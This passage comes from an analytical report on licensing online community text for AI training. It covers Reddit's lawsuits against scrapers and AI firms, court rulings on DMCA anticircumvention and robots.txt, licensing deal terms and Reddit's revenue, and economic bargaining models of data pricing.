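Kahn could therefore agree with Thompson that Reddit's claims have extra elements and still dismiss some of them for Alsup's reason. Neither federal ruling binds him. Reddit's complaint differs from X's, especially in the promises to users about deletion and the alleged misstatements about robots.txt. But Reddit also wants to charge for copying posts that belong to other people, which is what Alsup objected to most in X's case.

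The same tension affects how much money Reddit could win. Contract damages are meant to put the plaintiff where it would have been if the defendant had kept the agreement. Reddit could argue that Anthropic would then have bought a licence, so the damages should equal the fee. Anthropic could answer that it would have stayed off the site instead, and that a fee for using text belongs to the copyright owner. Claiming only the cost of the extra traffic would give Reddit a good answer to preemption but recover very little, while claiming the licence fee could recover much more but would make the lawsuit look much more like a copyright case.

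### Copying Reddit from Google's results

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in federal court in Manhattan. It accuses the scraping companies of taking Reddit text from Google's search results. Reddit (2025) alleges that they loaded almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and says that the contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

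The suit relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998 to protect copyrighted works online. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and selling tools for doing so. The measure here is SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots, which uses automated browser checks and CAPTCHA puzzles.

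This statute suits a platform that owns few copyrights, because it lets "any person injured" sue. It provides damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a judge counted each of the three billion pages as a separate act, the minimum would be $600 billion. A judge is unlikely to award that much, but the risk of paying even a tiny fraction of it could make a licence seem less expensive than a lawsuit.

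The defendants asked Judge Paul Engelmayer to dismiss the case. SerpApi argued that SearchGuard does not control access, since any human can read the same results. According to PPC Land, SerpApi relied on an earlier appeals court ruling, in which the court reasoned that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house with no lock on the front. Perplexity (2026) argued that Reddit had not accused it of scraping anything. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that, in an earlier motion, Perplexity complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged misconduct and said that merely buying scraped data was not illegal.

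On 31 July 2026 Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. He compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens only for a home's residents. By this reasoning, a measure that blocks bots can count as controlling access even though people get in freely. According to Loeb & Loeb, he also rejected the argument that snippets are too short for copyright, because the rule on short phrases covers names and slogans of a few words, not passages of several sentences.

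Engelmayer found that Reddit had plausibly alleged several injuries. One was to its copyright in posts it had written itself. Another was to its reputation, because scrapers defeat the deletion feature that helps people write candidly about addiction or fertility. He also accepted that Reddit could have lost profits, since SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. The California judges in the book cases had refused to count lost licence fees when deciding fair use, but Engelmayer was deciding only whether Reddit had suffered an injury it could sue over, which is a much easier test to meet.

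The statute protects only measures applied with the copyright owner's authority, and SearchGuard belongs to Google. Engelmayer traced that authority from the users to Reddit through the user agreement, and from Reddit to Google through their licensing deal. On this reasoning, the heating engineer who posted the boiler reply helped to authorise a security system they had probably never heard of. A California judge had dismissed Google's own DMCA claims against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences. Reddit, by contrast, had alleged specific restrictions on use and a duty to guard against unauthorised access. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a post on the lawyer's blog internetcases, concludes that carefully documented deals may strengthen other data owners' positions too. A licence can therefore bring in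 money and help the platform sue companies that have not bought one.

Perplexity could not avoid the claim by blaming its supplier, because Engelmayer held that Reddit had plausibly accused Perplexity of circumventing SearchGuard directly, by setting up the searches and running them with SerpApi's tool.

Engelmayer dismissed a further claim against SerpApi under a part of the statute that covers tools for defeating copy protection, because SearchGuard keeps bots out but does not control what anyone does with the text afterwards. He also held that the Copyright Act preempted Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because bypassing a barrier did not make them different in kind from a claim for unauthorised copying. Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion four months earlier, relying partly on bypassed safeguards. The judges were applying different states' laws, and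 Thompson also had a user agreement and alleged false statements to consider. Even so, their reasoning is hard to reconcile, and Anthropic can cite Engelmayer's in California.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether bypassing an access control is illegal only if it has some connection to copyright infringement. Engelmayer left the question open, finding that Reddit's allegations showed a sufficient connection if one is required. If other courts decide that no connection is necessary, a developer could win on fair use and still owe damages for how it got the text.

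Like Thompson's order, the ruling assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true, and the defendants can still contest them. The case was still at an early stage in November 2026, when, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*, Perplexity gave up trying to hire a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

### The legal force of robots.txt

A robots.txt file gives a site much weaker protection than SearchGuard. The digital publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, claiming that the company's bots had violated the DMCA by ignoring its robots.txt instructions. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the authors' and newspapers' cases in New York, dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn.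 The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) describes this as the first such ruling in an AI copyright case.

A crawler can ignore a robots.txt file without any effort, whereas SerpApi allegedly used proxy servers and false browser identities to get past Google's SearchGuard. A platform that wants the DMCA's protection therefore needs a barrier that stops some visitors. A login requirement, which Reddit has tested, would be one.

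A user agreement can make compliance with the file a condition of access, but the file alone does not create a contract, since a bot can load a page without agreeing to anything. A developer that publicly promises to obey such files and then ignores them may be liable for the false promise, as Reddit alleges of Anthropic. In the EU, the file can also serve as a machine-readable opt-out from text mining.

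### The objection that these claims close the open web

In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), the technology writer Mike Masnick argues that a win for Reddit would endanger AI companies as well as search engines and archives, which depend on programs that copy public pages. He adds that Perplexity links to the posts it uses, as a search engine does, and that Reddit is suing over text its users own and posted in public. SerpApi's chief executive, Julien Khaleghy, says in a press release (SerpApi, 2026) that people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wants to make money from their contributions.

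Reddit replies that public does not mean free for any use. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told Fortune that licences let the company enforce users' right to delete posts, protect their privacy and stop others from using the content to spam them. The point about deletion is reasonable, because someone who posts about an addiction and later removes the post has an interest in what happens to the copies, and copyright law does little in practice to protect that interest.

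But that interest does not explain why permission to copy in bulk should require a fee, or why the fee should go to Reddit. A court could require scrapers to honour deletions without giving platforms the power to charge. Engelmayer's reasoning about SearchGuard also does not distinguish between AI companies and other automated visitors, so the same kind of barrier could keep out a new search engine or a researcher. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages, to Reddit's home page, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive.

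## What the licensing deals sell and what they pay

AI developers can buy bulk access to online community text instead of risking a lawsuit. In early 2024, Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for such access. Neither company has published the contract, and most other AI licences are also secret, so outsiders have to infer the terms from announcements, press reports and the accounts that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

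### The parts of a contract

A single fee often covers several uses. On its July earnings call, Reddit (2026) listed four ways developers use its text: training, post-training (a later stage that chief executive Steve Huffman described as teaching models "how to talk"), grounding (basing an answer on retrieved posts), and as a search index. Huffman called the choices about training, AI summaries and ordinary search links "independent decisions", so Reddit could in principle sell one use and refuse another.

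When a contract ends, the developer loses the live feed but can keep offering models trained under the licence, unless the contract forbids it. The feed is worth more when the public pages are harder to copy. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit planned to start testing login-only access in late 2026, partly to keep AI scrapers out.

Some licences let the developer show the text to users as well as process it. Amazon's 2025 agreement with the *New York Times* covers both training and summaries in the Alexa assistant. Other licences restrict what users see. The book publisher HarperCollins sold AI training rights to some of its non-fiction titles on terms that limit how much of their wording a model may reproduce, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note in their table of major deals.

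Most licences are non-exclusive, so Reddit could sell the same archive to OpenAI three months after selling it to Google. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's contract with News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, as an exclusive one that earned a higher price. The exclusivity does not seem to be total, since Patel reported in *As Tech Firms Prioritize AI in News Dealings, Other Deals Get Cut* that Google agreed to pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year to develop AI-related content and products.

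News Corp takes part of its payment in credits, which are prepaid use of OpenAI's models. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, so the announced price of the deal overstates what OpenAI gives up. It may also overstate what News Corp gains, if the company would not otherwise have bought so much. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that a publisher that builds its products on one developer's models finds it expensive to switch. Reddit's agreement with OpenAI also included more than a fee. OpenAI said it would advertise on Reddit and Reddit would build features with OpenAI's models.

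A developer that has already copied the text may also want the seller to give up its claims over that copying. Anthropic's settlement with book authors bought only such a release. Anthropic had to delete the pirated files and got no permission to train on the books in future. It paid about $3,000 per work, while HarperCollins charged $5,000 per title for a licence to train. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because the settlement reflected the damages Anthropic risked for piracy. When one contract includes both a licence and a release, an outsider who knows only the total cannot tell how much of it paid for the text.

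### Flat fees, unit prices and payment by use

Reddit's contract with Google is the usual example of a flat fee. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year, whether its systems retrieve a given reply once or a million times. Both companies can plan around a fixed sum, and neither has to count retrievals. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) object in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* that a lump sum lets the buyer keep most of the gain from unforeseen uses.

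Other sellers charge by the unit. HarperCollins charges $5,000 per book, half of which goes to the author. The stock image company Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for roughly $6 million, or two to four cents each. Reddit does not price its posts individually, but Google's annual fee works out to about a third of a cent for each of the 17 billion posts and comments on the site at the end of 2023. Unit pricing suits a catalogue from which buyers can choose, but it would suit a forum badly because a comment such as "thanks, that fixed it" is worth almost nothing alone, even though it shows a developer that the reply above it was correct.

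A seller can also license a collection in parts. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, Chegg, a homework-help company that pays experts to write answers, earned $11 million in the first half of 2025 from AI licences covering less than 5% of its library. It can still license the rest. Reddit, by contrast, gives its main customers access to the whole site.

Payment by use is rarer. Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, receives at least $16 million a year from OpenAI plus a variable amount. Perplexity shares revenue with a group of news publishers. Under such terms a publisher earns more if readers and chatbots use its articles often, but it bears the risk that they will not. The fixed part of Dotdash Meredith's contract limits that risk.

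### What two surveys of the market found

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported data deals, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and recorded the buyer, the seller, the kind of material and any price. News accounted for 26 deals, images for 16, academic work for 15 and user-generated content for 14. Only 16 deals had a disclosed amount, and these add up to $677.3 million. Only three of the deals for user-generated content had a disclosed amount: Google's with Reddit, Perplexity's with the review site Yelp, and X's sale of access to its posts.

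The total is hard to interpret because it combines payments for different lengths of time. It includes all five years of News Corp's contract with OpenAI, at $250 million, but only one year of Reddit's with Google. If Jia and colleagues had counted one year of each, the total would have been $477.3 million and Reddit's fee would have been larger than News Corp's. They used the lowest figure when press reports gave a range.

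Some of the 73 entries are not licences. Jia and colleagues mark four as litigation, including the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, and another is based on a report that Apple was negotiating with publishers. They acknowledge that their list misses private deals and over-represents large, English-language and American ones.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas worked from the same kinds of public sources. They mapped 78 deals in a diagram that connects each provider with its buyers, and gave terms for 24 major ones. Those 24 include transactions that are not content licences, such as Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Google's contract with Reddit is the only sale of community text among the 24.

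The two surveys sometimes give different figures for the same seller. For the academic publisher Wiley, Jia and colleagues report $44 million, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report $23 million. For the health-data company Tempus, the figures are $72.8 million and $200 million over three years. Some of these gaps probably arise because the surveys count different buyers or periods, which press reports do not always separate. Both surveys also cover far fewer deals than the roughly 280 that Jurcys and Fenwick counted. The surveys are better evidence of what terms exist than of how much money changes hands.

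### A small group of buyers

OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of Jia and colleagues' 73 entries, Google in six and Perplexity in three, while eight entries do not name the buyer. OpenAI accounts for about 44% of the disclosed money, and nearly all of that share comes from its contract with News Corp. The sellers of community text depend on the same few companies. Jia and colleagues list OpenAI as a buyer from Reddit, Stack Overflow, Tumblr and WordPress, and the only other buyers they list for those four are Google and the image-generation company Midjourney.

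Two of OpenAI's 24 entries in these counts are lawsuits, and two of Google's six are research agreements that its laboratory DeepMind made with British hospitals in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI has announced many of its deals, but a survey based on announcements misses developers that buy quietly, so the market may have more buyers than the lists show. Huffman told analysts that Reddit has seen interest from "more and more people" with different uses and at different scales, but he was speaking as a seller and didn't name any of them.

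### Reddit's licensing revenue

In its February 2024 IPO filing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts that would pay it at least $203 million over the next two to three years, according to 404 Media. This was the total that buyers had agreed to pay, though Jia and colleagues treat it as money Reddit had already received. If Google's contract ran for three years at $60 million a year, it made up $180 million of the $203 million. Before announcing its agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, Reddit expected more than $66 million in licensing revenue that year, according to The Information.

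Reports differ on how much OpenAI pays Reddit. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) estimates about $70 million a year, while Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* puts the fee at $60 million. On these figures, Google and OpenAI together would pay $120 million to $130 million a year.

Reddit does not publish a separate figure for licensing, but includes it in "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. The annual figures below come from Reddit's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it filed with the SEC in February. The quarterly figures come from its July earnings call and from Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026).

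| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Other revenue as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804.0 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300.2 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,202.5 million | 6.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $43 million | $805 million | 5.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

Data licensing makes up most of this revenue line, according to PPC Land, but not all of it. Reddit's previous annual report named content licensing and the company's "user economy" as sources of revenue besides advertising, and Reddit also sells Premium subscriptions. Asianet Newsable attributes about $140 million of 2025 revenue to Google and OpenAI, but that is the entire line and would leave nothing for subscriptions or smaller licensees. The reported fees of $120 million to $130 million are more plausible.

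Reddit's quarterly figures for 2025 look like the product of flat fees. Other revenue was $35 million in the second quarter and $36 million in the third, which Reddit (2025) reported as a rise of 7% on the year before. It stayed at $36 million in the fourth quarter, while advertising revenue grew by about 25% from the third. Growth in other revenue then rose to 24% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35% in the third. New licensees, larger contracts or other products could each explain the faster growth, but Reddit has not said which did.

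### When the contracts end

Press reports differ on when Reddit's main contracts end. Asianet Newsable says the Google and OpenAI deals are both due for renewal in 2026. Quartz (2026) wrote in July that the Google agreement was "ending soon" and that the companies were discussing a renewal, and The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* also described it as near its end. On Reddit's earnings call that month, however, a Citi analyst placed the renewals early in the first quarter, meaning early 2027, and Huffman did not correct him.

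Reddit's accounts support the later date. At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million still to come from contracts with original terms of more than a year, mainly content licences. It expected to earn $118.9 million of this in 2026 and only $24.8 million in 2027. If the main contracts had ended in mid-2026, the 2026 figure would probably have been much lower. Other revenue was also still growing in the third quarter.

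The $24.8 million equals about two and a half months of revenue at the 2026 rate, which would fit all the contracts ending together in March 2027. It also equals about five months of one $60 million-a-year contract. That would fit almost exactly if OpenAI's deal ran for three years from May 2024 and Google's ended around the start of 2027. Neither developer has published its dates, and the accounts don't show which pattern is right. In both cases, 2026 is the last full year of the original terms. The reports of a 2026 renewal therefore make sense if they describe when the companies had to negotiate, though some of the shorter contracts from early 2024 may have ended that year.

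### How the publishers' deals compare

News Corp's contract is worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, partly in credits. Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year for a package that includes its recipe site and its sports publication, The Athletic. Reddit gets more from Google alone than either publisher gets from its buyer, and can still sell the same text to others.

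Reddit sells far more text than the publishers do, and a faster feed, and its price also depends on how well each side bargains. The price therefore does not show that a developer gains more from forum posts than from journalism. Unlike Reddit, the publishers own most of the text they license, but they have to pay for the reporting. Reddit pays nothing for most of its posts and can keep most of the fee after covering hosting and legal costs.

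Licensing also matters more to some sellers than to others. The documentary company Curiosity Stream earned $20 million to $30 million from it in 2025, about a quarter of its revenue. Reddit's other revenue was larger than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but it was only about 5% of the company's total because advertising had grown so quickly. If a licence lapsed, Reddit would lose little of its revenue but a larger share of its profit, since delivering text to a few customers costs little compared with running a site for 130 million daily users.

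### Reddit's proposal for prices that rise with use

By September 2025 Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about replacing the flat fee. Reddit would earn more as its text became more important to AI answers, under the dynamic pricing that Bloomberg reported and CJR describes. Sherwood News quotes Huffman telling investors that July that "every variable has changed since we signed those first deals". The analytics company Profound found that Reddit was the site Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, and the site ChatGPT cited second most. Under a flat fee, Reddit earned no extra licensing money from those citations.

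If Google paid a fifth of a cent each time an AI answer cited a Reddit thread, it would owe the same $60 million at 30 billion citations a year. Doubling the citations would double the payment. The companies could also keep a fixed fee and add a charge for use above a set level, an arrangement similar to Dotdash Meredith's contract.

Reddit and Google would first have to agree on what counts as use. When someone asks about a leaking boiler, Google's system might retrieve an engineer's Reddit reply and discard it, use it without a link, or cite it. A charge for citations alone would give Google a reason to cite Reddit less often while drawing on its posts. A charge for every retrieval would be harder to avoid, but Reddit would need the right to inspect Google's logs, the only record of how many retrievals there were. Neither charge would cover training, so Reddit would still need a separate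 fee for that.

Charging per use also changes each side's incentives. One more retrieval from Reddit costs the developer almost nothing under a flat fee, but under per-use pricing the developer saves money whenever it can use an equally good answer from another site. Reddit would earn more from threads that chatbots often cite, regardless of who wrote them. CJR reports that brands already flood some Reddit threads with AI-generated posts to make themselves more visible in search and AI answers. Unless the contract excluded such posts, Reddit would collect a fee when a chatbot repeated them.

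Besides money, Reddit wants Google to encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums, so that people who arrive from a search would write some of the text that Google later licenses. Huffman repeated the idea in July 2026, after reports that Reddit might end Google's access for AI training, saying that Reddit was interested in more than "traffic or clicks" and wanted to bring people into its communities. Asked whether he could imagine not licensing to Google and OpenAI in 2027, he answered that "the range of outcomes is wide". According to Asianet Newsable, Wells Fargo analysts have forecast $550 million from new AI deals, almost four times Reddit's entire other revenue in 2025.

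## How bargaining sets the price of a text source

The price Reddit and Google can agree on in a new contract depends on what each would get without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A developer that can get the text cheaply some other way won't pay much for a licence, and a platform that loses little by licensing will accept a low fee.

### A formula for the price

A simple model of one developer and one platform needs four quantities:

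- m is the marginal value of the text, meaning what it adds to the developer's product given all the other text the developer has.
- L is the expected cost of taking the text without a licence, including lawyers, damages and the work of getting past technical barriers.
- k is what the platform gives up by licensing, such as the cost of running a feed and the visits it loses to chatbots.
- b is the platform's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1.

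Without a licence, the developer can do without the text and gain nothing, or copy it and gain m − L. It will therefore pay no more than m or L, whichever is smaller. The platform will accept no less than k. If the smaller of m and L exceeds k, both sides can gain from a deal, and the platform receives a share b of the difference:

price = k + b × (min(m, L) − k)

Suppose the text is worth 100 to the developer, copying it would cost 30, and the platform gives up 10 by licensing. Any price between 10 and 30 leaves both sides better off than no deal. If they have equal bargaining power (b = 0.5), they settle on 20. The developer keeps 80 of the 100, and the platform gains 10 after its own costs.

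The 30 might consist of 10 in legal and technical costs and a 20% chance of owing 100 in damages. If a court ruling against fair use raised that chance to 95%, L would rise to 105. The developer would then rather go without the text than copy it, so the range of possible prices would run from 10 to 100 and the price would rise to 55. A better technical barrier also raises L and could have the same effect, but only for text the developer has not yet downloaded.

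As long as copying costs less than the text is worth, the price doesn't depend on how valuable the text is. If m doubled from 100 to 200 in the original example, the price would still be 20. So the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays for access to Reddit would be consistent with the text being worth $120 million or several billion.

The letter b represents whatever else affects the split, such as which side can more easily wait. At b = 0 the platform receives only k. This happens when a developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the platform will accept anything that covers its losses.

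### What the formula leaves out

Damages are a cost to the developer and income for whoever wins the lawsuit. If the platform in the example expected to win 8 in court after paying its lawyers, it would give up that 8 by licensing, so its minimum would rise from 10 to 18 and the price from 20 to 24. Platforms that host other people's writing benefit less from this than publishers do, because copyright damages go to the owner of the text.

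Harm from unlicensed copying lowers the price. Suppose that 8 of the 10 the platform gives up comes from visits lost when a chatbot answers its users' questions. If the developer would copy the text anyway, the platform loses those visits with or without a licence, so it gives up only 2 by signing, and the price falls to 16. A platform that loses a lot from copying may therefore accept less money, unless it can stop the copying.

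The formula also assumes that both sides know all four numbers. A developer and a platform may disagree about what the text is worth or how a judge will rule, and so fail to reach a deal that would have helped them both. The formula also treats each negotiation in isolation. Reddit has other customers, who may ask for the same price, and a licence with strict terms can strengthen its lawsuits against scrapers. It could reasonably turn down an offer from one developer that would look good on its own.

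### Two forums with overlapping text

The marginal value of a forum depends on what other text the developer can get. Suppose two programming forums answer many of the same questions. Either alone is worth 80 to a developer, and both together are worth 100. For simplicity, assume that the developer cannot copy them, that licensing costs the forums nothing, and that each negotiation splits the gain equally.

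If the forums negotiate separately, the developer bargains with each one expecting to have the other's text. Adding one forum's text to the other's raises the total value from 80 to 100, so each forum adds 20 and receives half of that, or 10. The developer pays 20 in total for text worth 100. If the forums negotiate together, the developer gets nothing unless it reaches a deal with them, so they split the full 100 with it and receive 50 between them.

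Suppose instead that one forum describes faults in machines and the other explains how to repair them. Each alone is worth 20 to the developer, and both together are worth 100. Losing either would cost the developer 80, so if the forums negotiate separately, each receives 40, for a total of 80. If they negotiated together, they would receive only 50. Economists call the programming forums substitutes and the repair forums complements.

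These prices assume that if talks with one forum fail, the developer's contract with the other stays the same. But the remaining forum might ask for more. A programming forum left as the only seller would split its value of 80 equally with the developer, leaving the developer 40. If the developer signs both forums and pays each p, it keeps 100 − 2p, which is 60 − 2p more than it would keep with only one. An equal split makes this gain equal to p, so each forum gets 20. The same calculation gives each repair forum 30.

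| | Value of each forum alone | Value of both | Total paid in separate deals | Total if the other forum can renegotiate | Total paid in a joint deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming forums (substitutes) | 80 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Repair forums (complements) | 20 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 |

Renegotiation narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. For strong complements, it is also a more realistic assumption than fixed contracts. Suppose a developer needs text from three forums, which is worth 100 together, and any two are worthless without the third. Equal splits with fixed contracts would give each forum 50. The developer would owe 150 for text worth 100, so it would reject the deals.

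The argument comes from research on trade unions. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) modelled a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to organise together. They form one union if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and separate unions if it needs both. The programming forums are like the interchangeable workers, whom the firm can play off against each other until they join forces. The result can change when, for instance, suppliers sell to several competing buyers and negotiate a fixed fee as well as a unit price.

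Overlap also limits how much a stronger copyright law can help the forums. Suppose the developer could copy either programming forum at a cost of 30. If the forums negotiate separately, each still receives 10, because a forum that adds only 20 isn't worth copying for 30. If they negotiate jointly, they get only 25 between them, because the developer could copy one forum and gain 50 if the talks failed. A ruling that made copying prohibitively expensive would double the joint price to 50 but leave the separate prices at 10 each.

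### Why people sell their data cheaply

Overlap between forums lowers what the buyer would pay, and overlap between people can also lower what the seller asks. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies this second effect with a model of an online platform that buys personal data from its users. The simplest example has two users, here called Ann and Ben. Knowing about each is worth 1 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at 0.5, and the two are so alike that data about one reveals almost everything about the other.

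The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Ann is willing to sell because she values her privacy less than the platform values her data. Once she sells, the platform knows nearly everything about Ben, so he has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But Ben's data also reveals Ann, so she has little to protect either, and the platform can lower its offer to her as well. It gets both sets of data for close to zero, although Ann would have asked for 0.5 if she had been the only user.

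Economists call this a data externality, because each sale affects someone who took no part in it. In the pricing formula, b is 0 and the price equals k, which shrinks as other people sell. More precisely, each user's price is the value that user places on privacy multiplied by the extra information only their data would reveal.

The price need not fall to zero when the data contain random errors, because a second reading still helps the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues work this out for two users who both value their privacy at v, where ρ is the correlation between them. When both sell, each receives

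v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

When both users sell their data, each is paid half of v if they have nothing in common and a sixth of v if they are identical. If the correlation between them is above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both users' data than it would pay for one user's alone. With any number of users, nobody's price goes up when more people sell.

Data can sell for a low price even when the people it describes lose a lot. If Ben values his privacy at 5, the platform gains information worth 2 in total while Ann and Ben lose 5.5. Ben cannot prevent this by refusing to sell, because Ann's data already reveals information about him. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms does not correct the low prices and may leave people worse off.

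*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a company that buys data from consumers and resells it, which is closer to Reddit's position between its users and AI developers. Here too, the company can pay people less because they are similar to each other. As the number of consumers grows, the company can capture the whole value of the information.

A forum post is already public, so its writer usually has less privacy to sell than Ann or Ben. But the argument also applies to people who object to AI training for other reasons. If fifty heating engineers have explained expansion vessels, withholding one reply won't stop chatbots from explaining them, so an engineer who objects to training has little reason to hold out for a high price. The argument doesn't apply to the work of writing, because other people's replies don't shorten the hour an engineer needs to write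 a new one.

### A dominant buyer and original work

Dai and colleagues include the cost of that work in a model of one AI developer and many creators. The developer wants to find the best answer to a user's question, and the model represents that answer as an unknown number. Each creator supplies an estimate of the number with two errors. One is personal and shrinks as the creator works harder. The other comes from a convention or prejudice that creators share to different degrees. Dai and colleagues call creators "original" if they have almost none of the shared error.

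The developer offers each creator a price per unit of effort, the creators decide how hard to work, and the developer combines their estimates. The developer's revenue rises in proportion to the precision of the combined estimate (1 divided by its variance). Supplying h units of effort costs a creator (c/2)h², where c is a constant, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

Suppose c is 1 for an original creator. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the precision, however much the creator has already done. The two sides together gain the most from one unit of effort, because any more would cost more than it adds. That unit adds 1 and costs 0.5, so the total gain is 0.5.

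But a creator who is offered a price p supplies only p units. To get the full unit, the developer would have to pay a price of 1, which would leave it no profit. Its profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.5. At that price, the creator supplies half a unit and receives 0.25, half of which covers the cost of the effort. The developer also keeps 0.25, and the total gain falls to 0.375. An employer that dominates a local labour market holds down wages for the same reason, since hiring more people would mean paying everyone more.

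Creators in a large, similar crowd come closer to the ideal level of effort than an original creator does. The developer cannot average away an error that the creators all share, so each further unit of their effort adds less than the one before. If the developer cut the crowd's effort in half, the next unit would become about four times as valuable, and the developer would gain by buying more. As the crowd grows, each member's effort approaches 1/∛2 of the ideal, or about 79%, compared with 50% for an original creator.

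Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty", meaning that original creators fall further short of the effort that would be best for everyone. That best level is also much higher for them than for the crowd. The name is slightly misleading, because original creators are not paid less per unit of effort. In the model, every creator is paid half of what their last unit of effort adds, and that half is largest for original creators. Distinctive text therefore still earns more than redundant text, as it did with the two forums.

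The shortfall comes from the developer's power to set prices. The similarity between creators only affects how it is distributed.

### How well the assumptions hold

In Dai and colleagues' model, nobody writes anything if the developer can take text for free. That is hard to reconcile with Reddit, where people mostly write without pay. The model fits professional writers better than volunteers, whose effort depends mainly on things other than the licence price. It also concerns text that people have yet to write. When a developer underpays for an existing archive, the platform loses money, but the effort that went into the archive does not change.

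The assumption of a single buyer is also too strong. Google and OpenAI both license Reddit, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list *Le Monde* as a seller to both OpenAI and Perplexity. Jia and colleagues cite reports of Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI looking for training data. But a few large buyers can still hold prices down, because they can all license the same text without having to outbid one another.

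A second buyer may widen the shortfall. Suppose another developer values the creator's work just as highly and also pays for each unit of effort. Each developer benefits from effort the other pays for, so each offers only a third of what a unit is worth to it. The creator's effort rises from half a unit to two thirds, but the ideal level doubles to two units because the work now improves two products. The creator therefore supplies only a third of the ideal level, down from half.

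Dai and colleagues also let the buyer set every price. In *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets*, Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite case, in which several sellers set prices for buyers with limited budgets, and showed that a stable set of prices may not exist. Suppose one rich developer wants only forum A's text, while many small developers prefer A's but will buy forum B's if it is cheap enough. B undercuts A to win the small developers, and A cuts its price to win them back. Eventually A does better by giving up on them and charging the rich developer as much as that developer can pay. B can then raise its price too, and the cycle starts again.

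A forum can always sell another copy of its text, so it may still have a reason to cut its price when a factory that had sold its entire stock would not. In the worst case that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues constructed, whatever prices the sellers set, at least one could increase its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price. Such cases may be rare, because when they simulated a market in which firms buy news to predict share prices, the sellers settled on stable prices every time.

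The assumption that buyers pay for effort is another simplification. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer can't normally observe how hard someone worked, and have in mind measures of quality such as automatic tests of computer code. Actual contracts rarely use such measures. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that OpenAI and Meta paid creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished video, which rewards length. A flat fee to a platform does not depend on effort at all.

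A developer could get the ideal amount of work by paying a higher unit price and charging the creator a fixed fee. In the example with one original creator, it could charge 0.5 in advance and pay 1 per unit of effort. The creator would do a full unit of work and end up with nothing after costs, while the developer would keep the entire gain. Dai and colleagues think creators would refuse to pay a fee to their own customer and would doubt the developer's promise to pay them later, so they propose an intermediary that negotiates for creators instead.

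The 50% figure depends on how the developer earns money. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the value of data by how much it reduces error. If the developer's revenue depended on the same measure, a market of only original creators would also reach 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues defend their revenue assumption by arguing that AI models gain new abilities when their errors fall below certain levels.

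Originality has a narrow meaning in the model. Anything creators share is an error, so a creator's work is better the less it has in common with the others'. But on a real forum, ten people may give the same advice about a boiler because it is correct, and an eleventh may give original advice that is wrong. The penalty applies most clearly where an unusual reply corrects a mistake that everyone else repeats.

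### Hiring experts instead

A developer may also be able to pay people to write a replacement for the text it wants. This outside option limits the price even where copying is illegal. In the first example, the price was 55 once the developer could no longer afford to copy. If it could commission equally useful text for 60, it would pay at most 60 for a licence, and the negotiated price would fall to 35.

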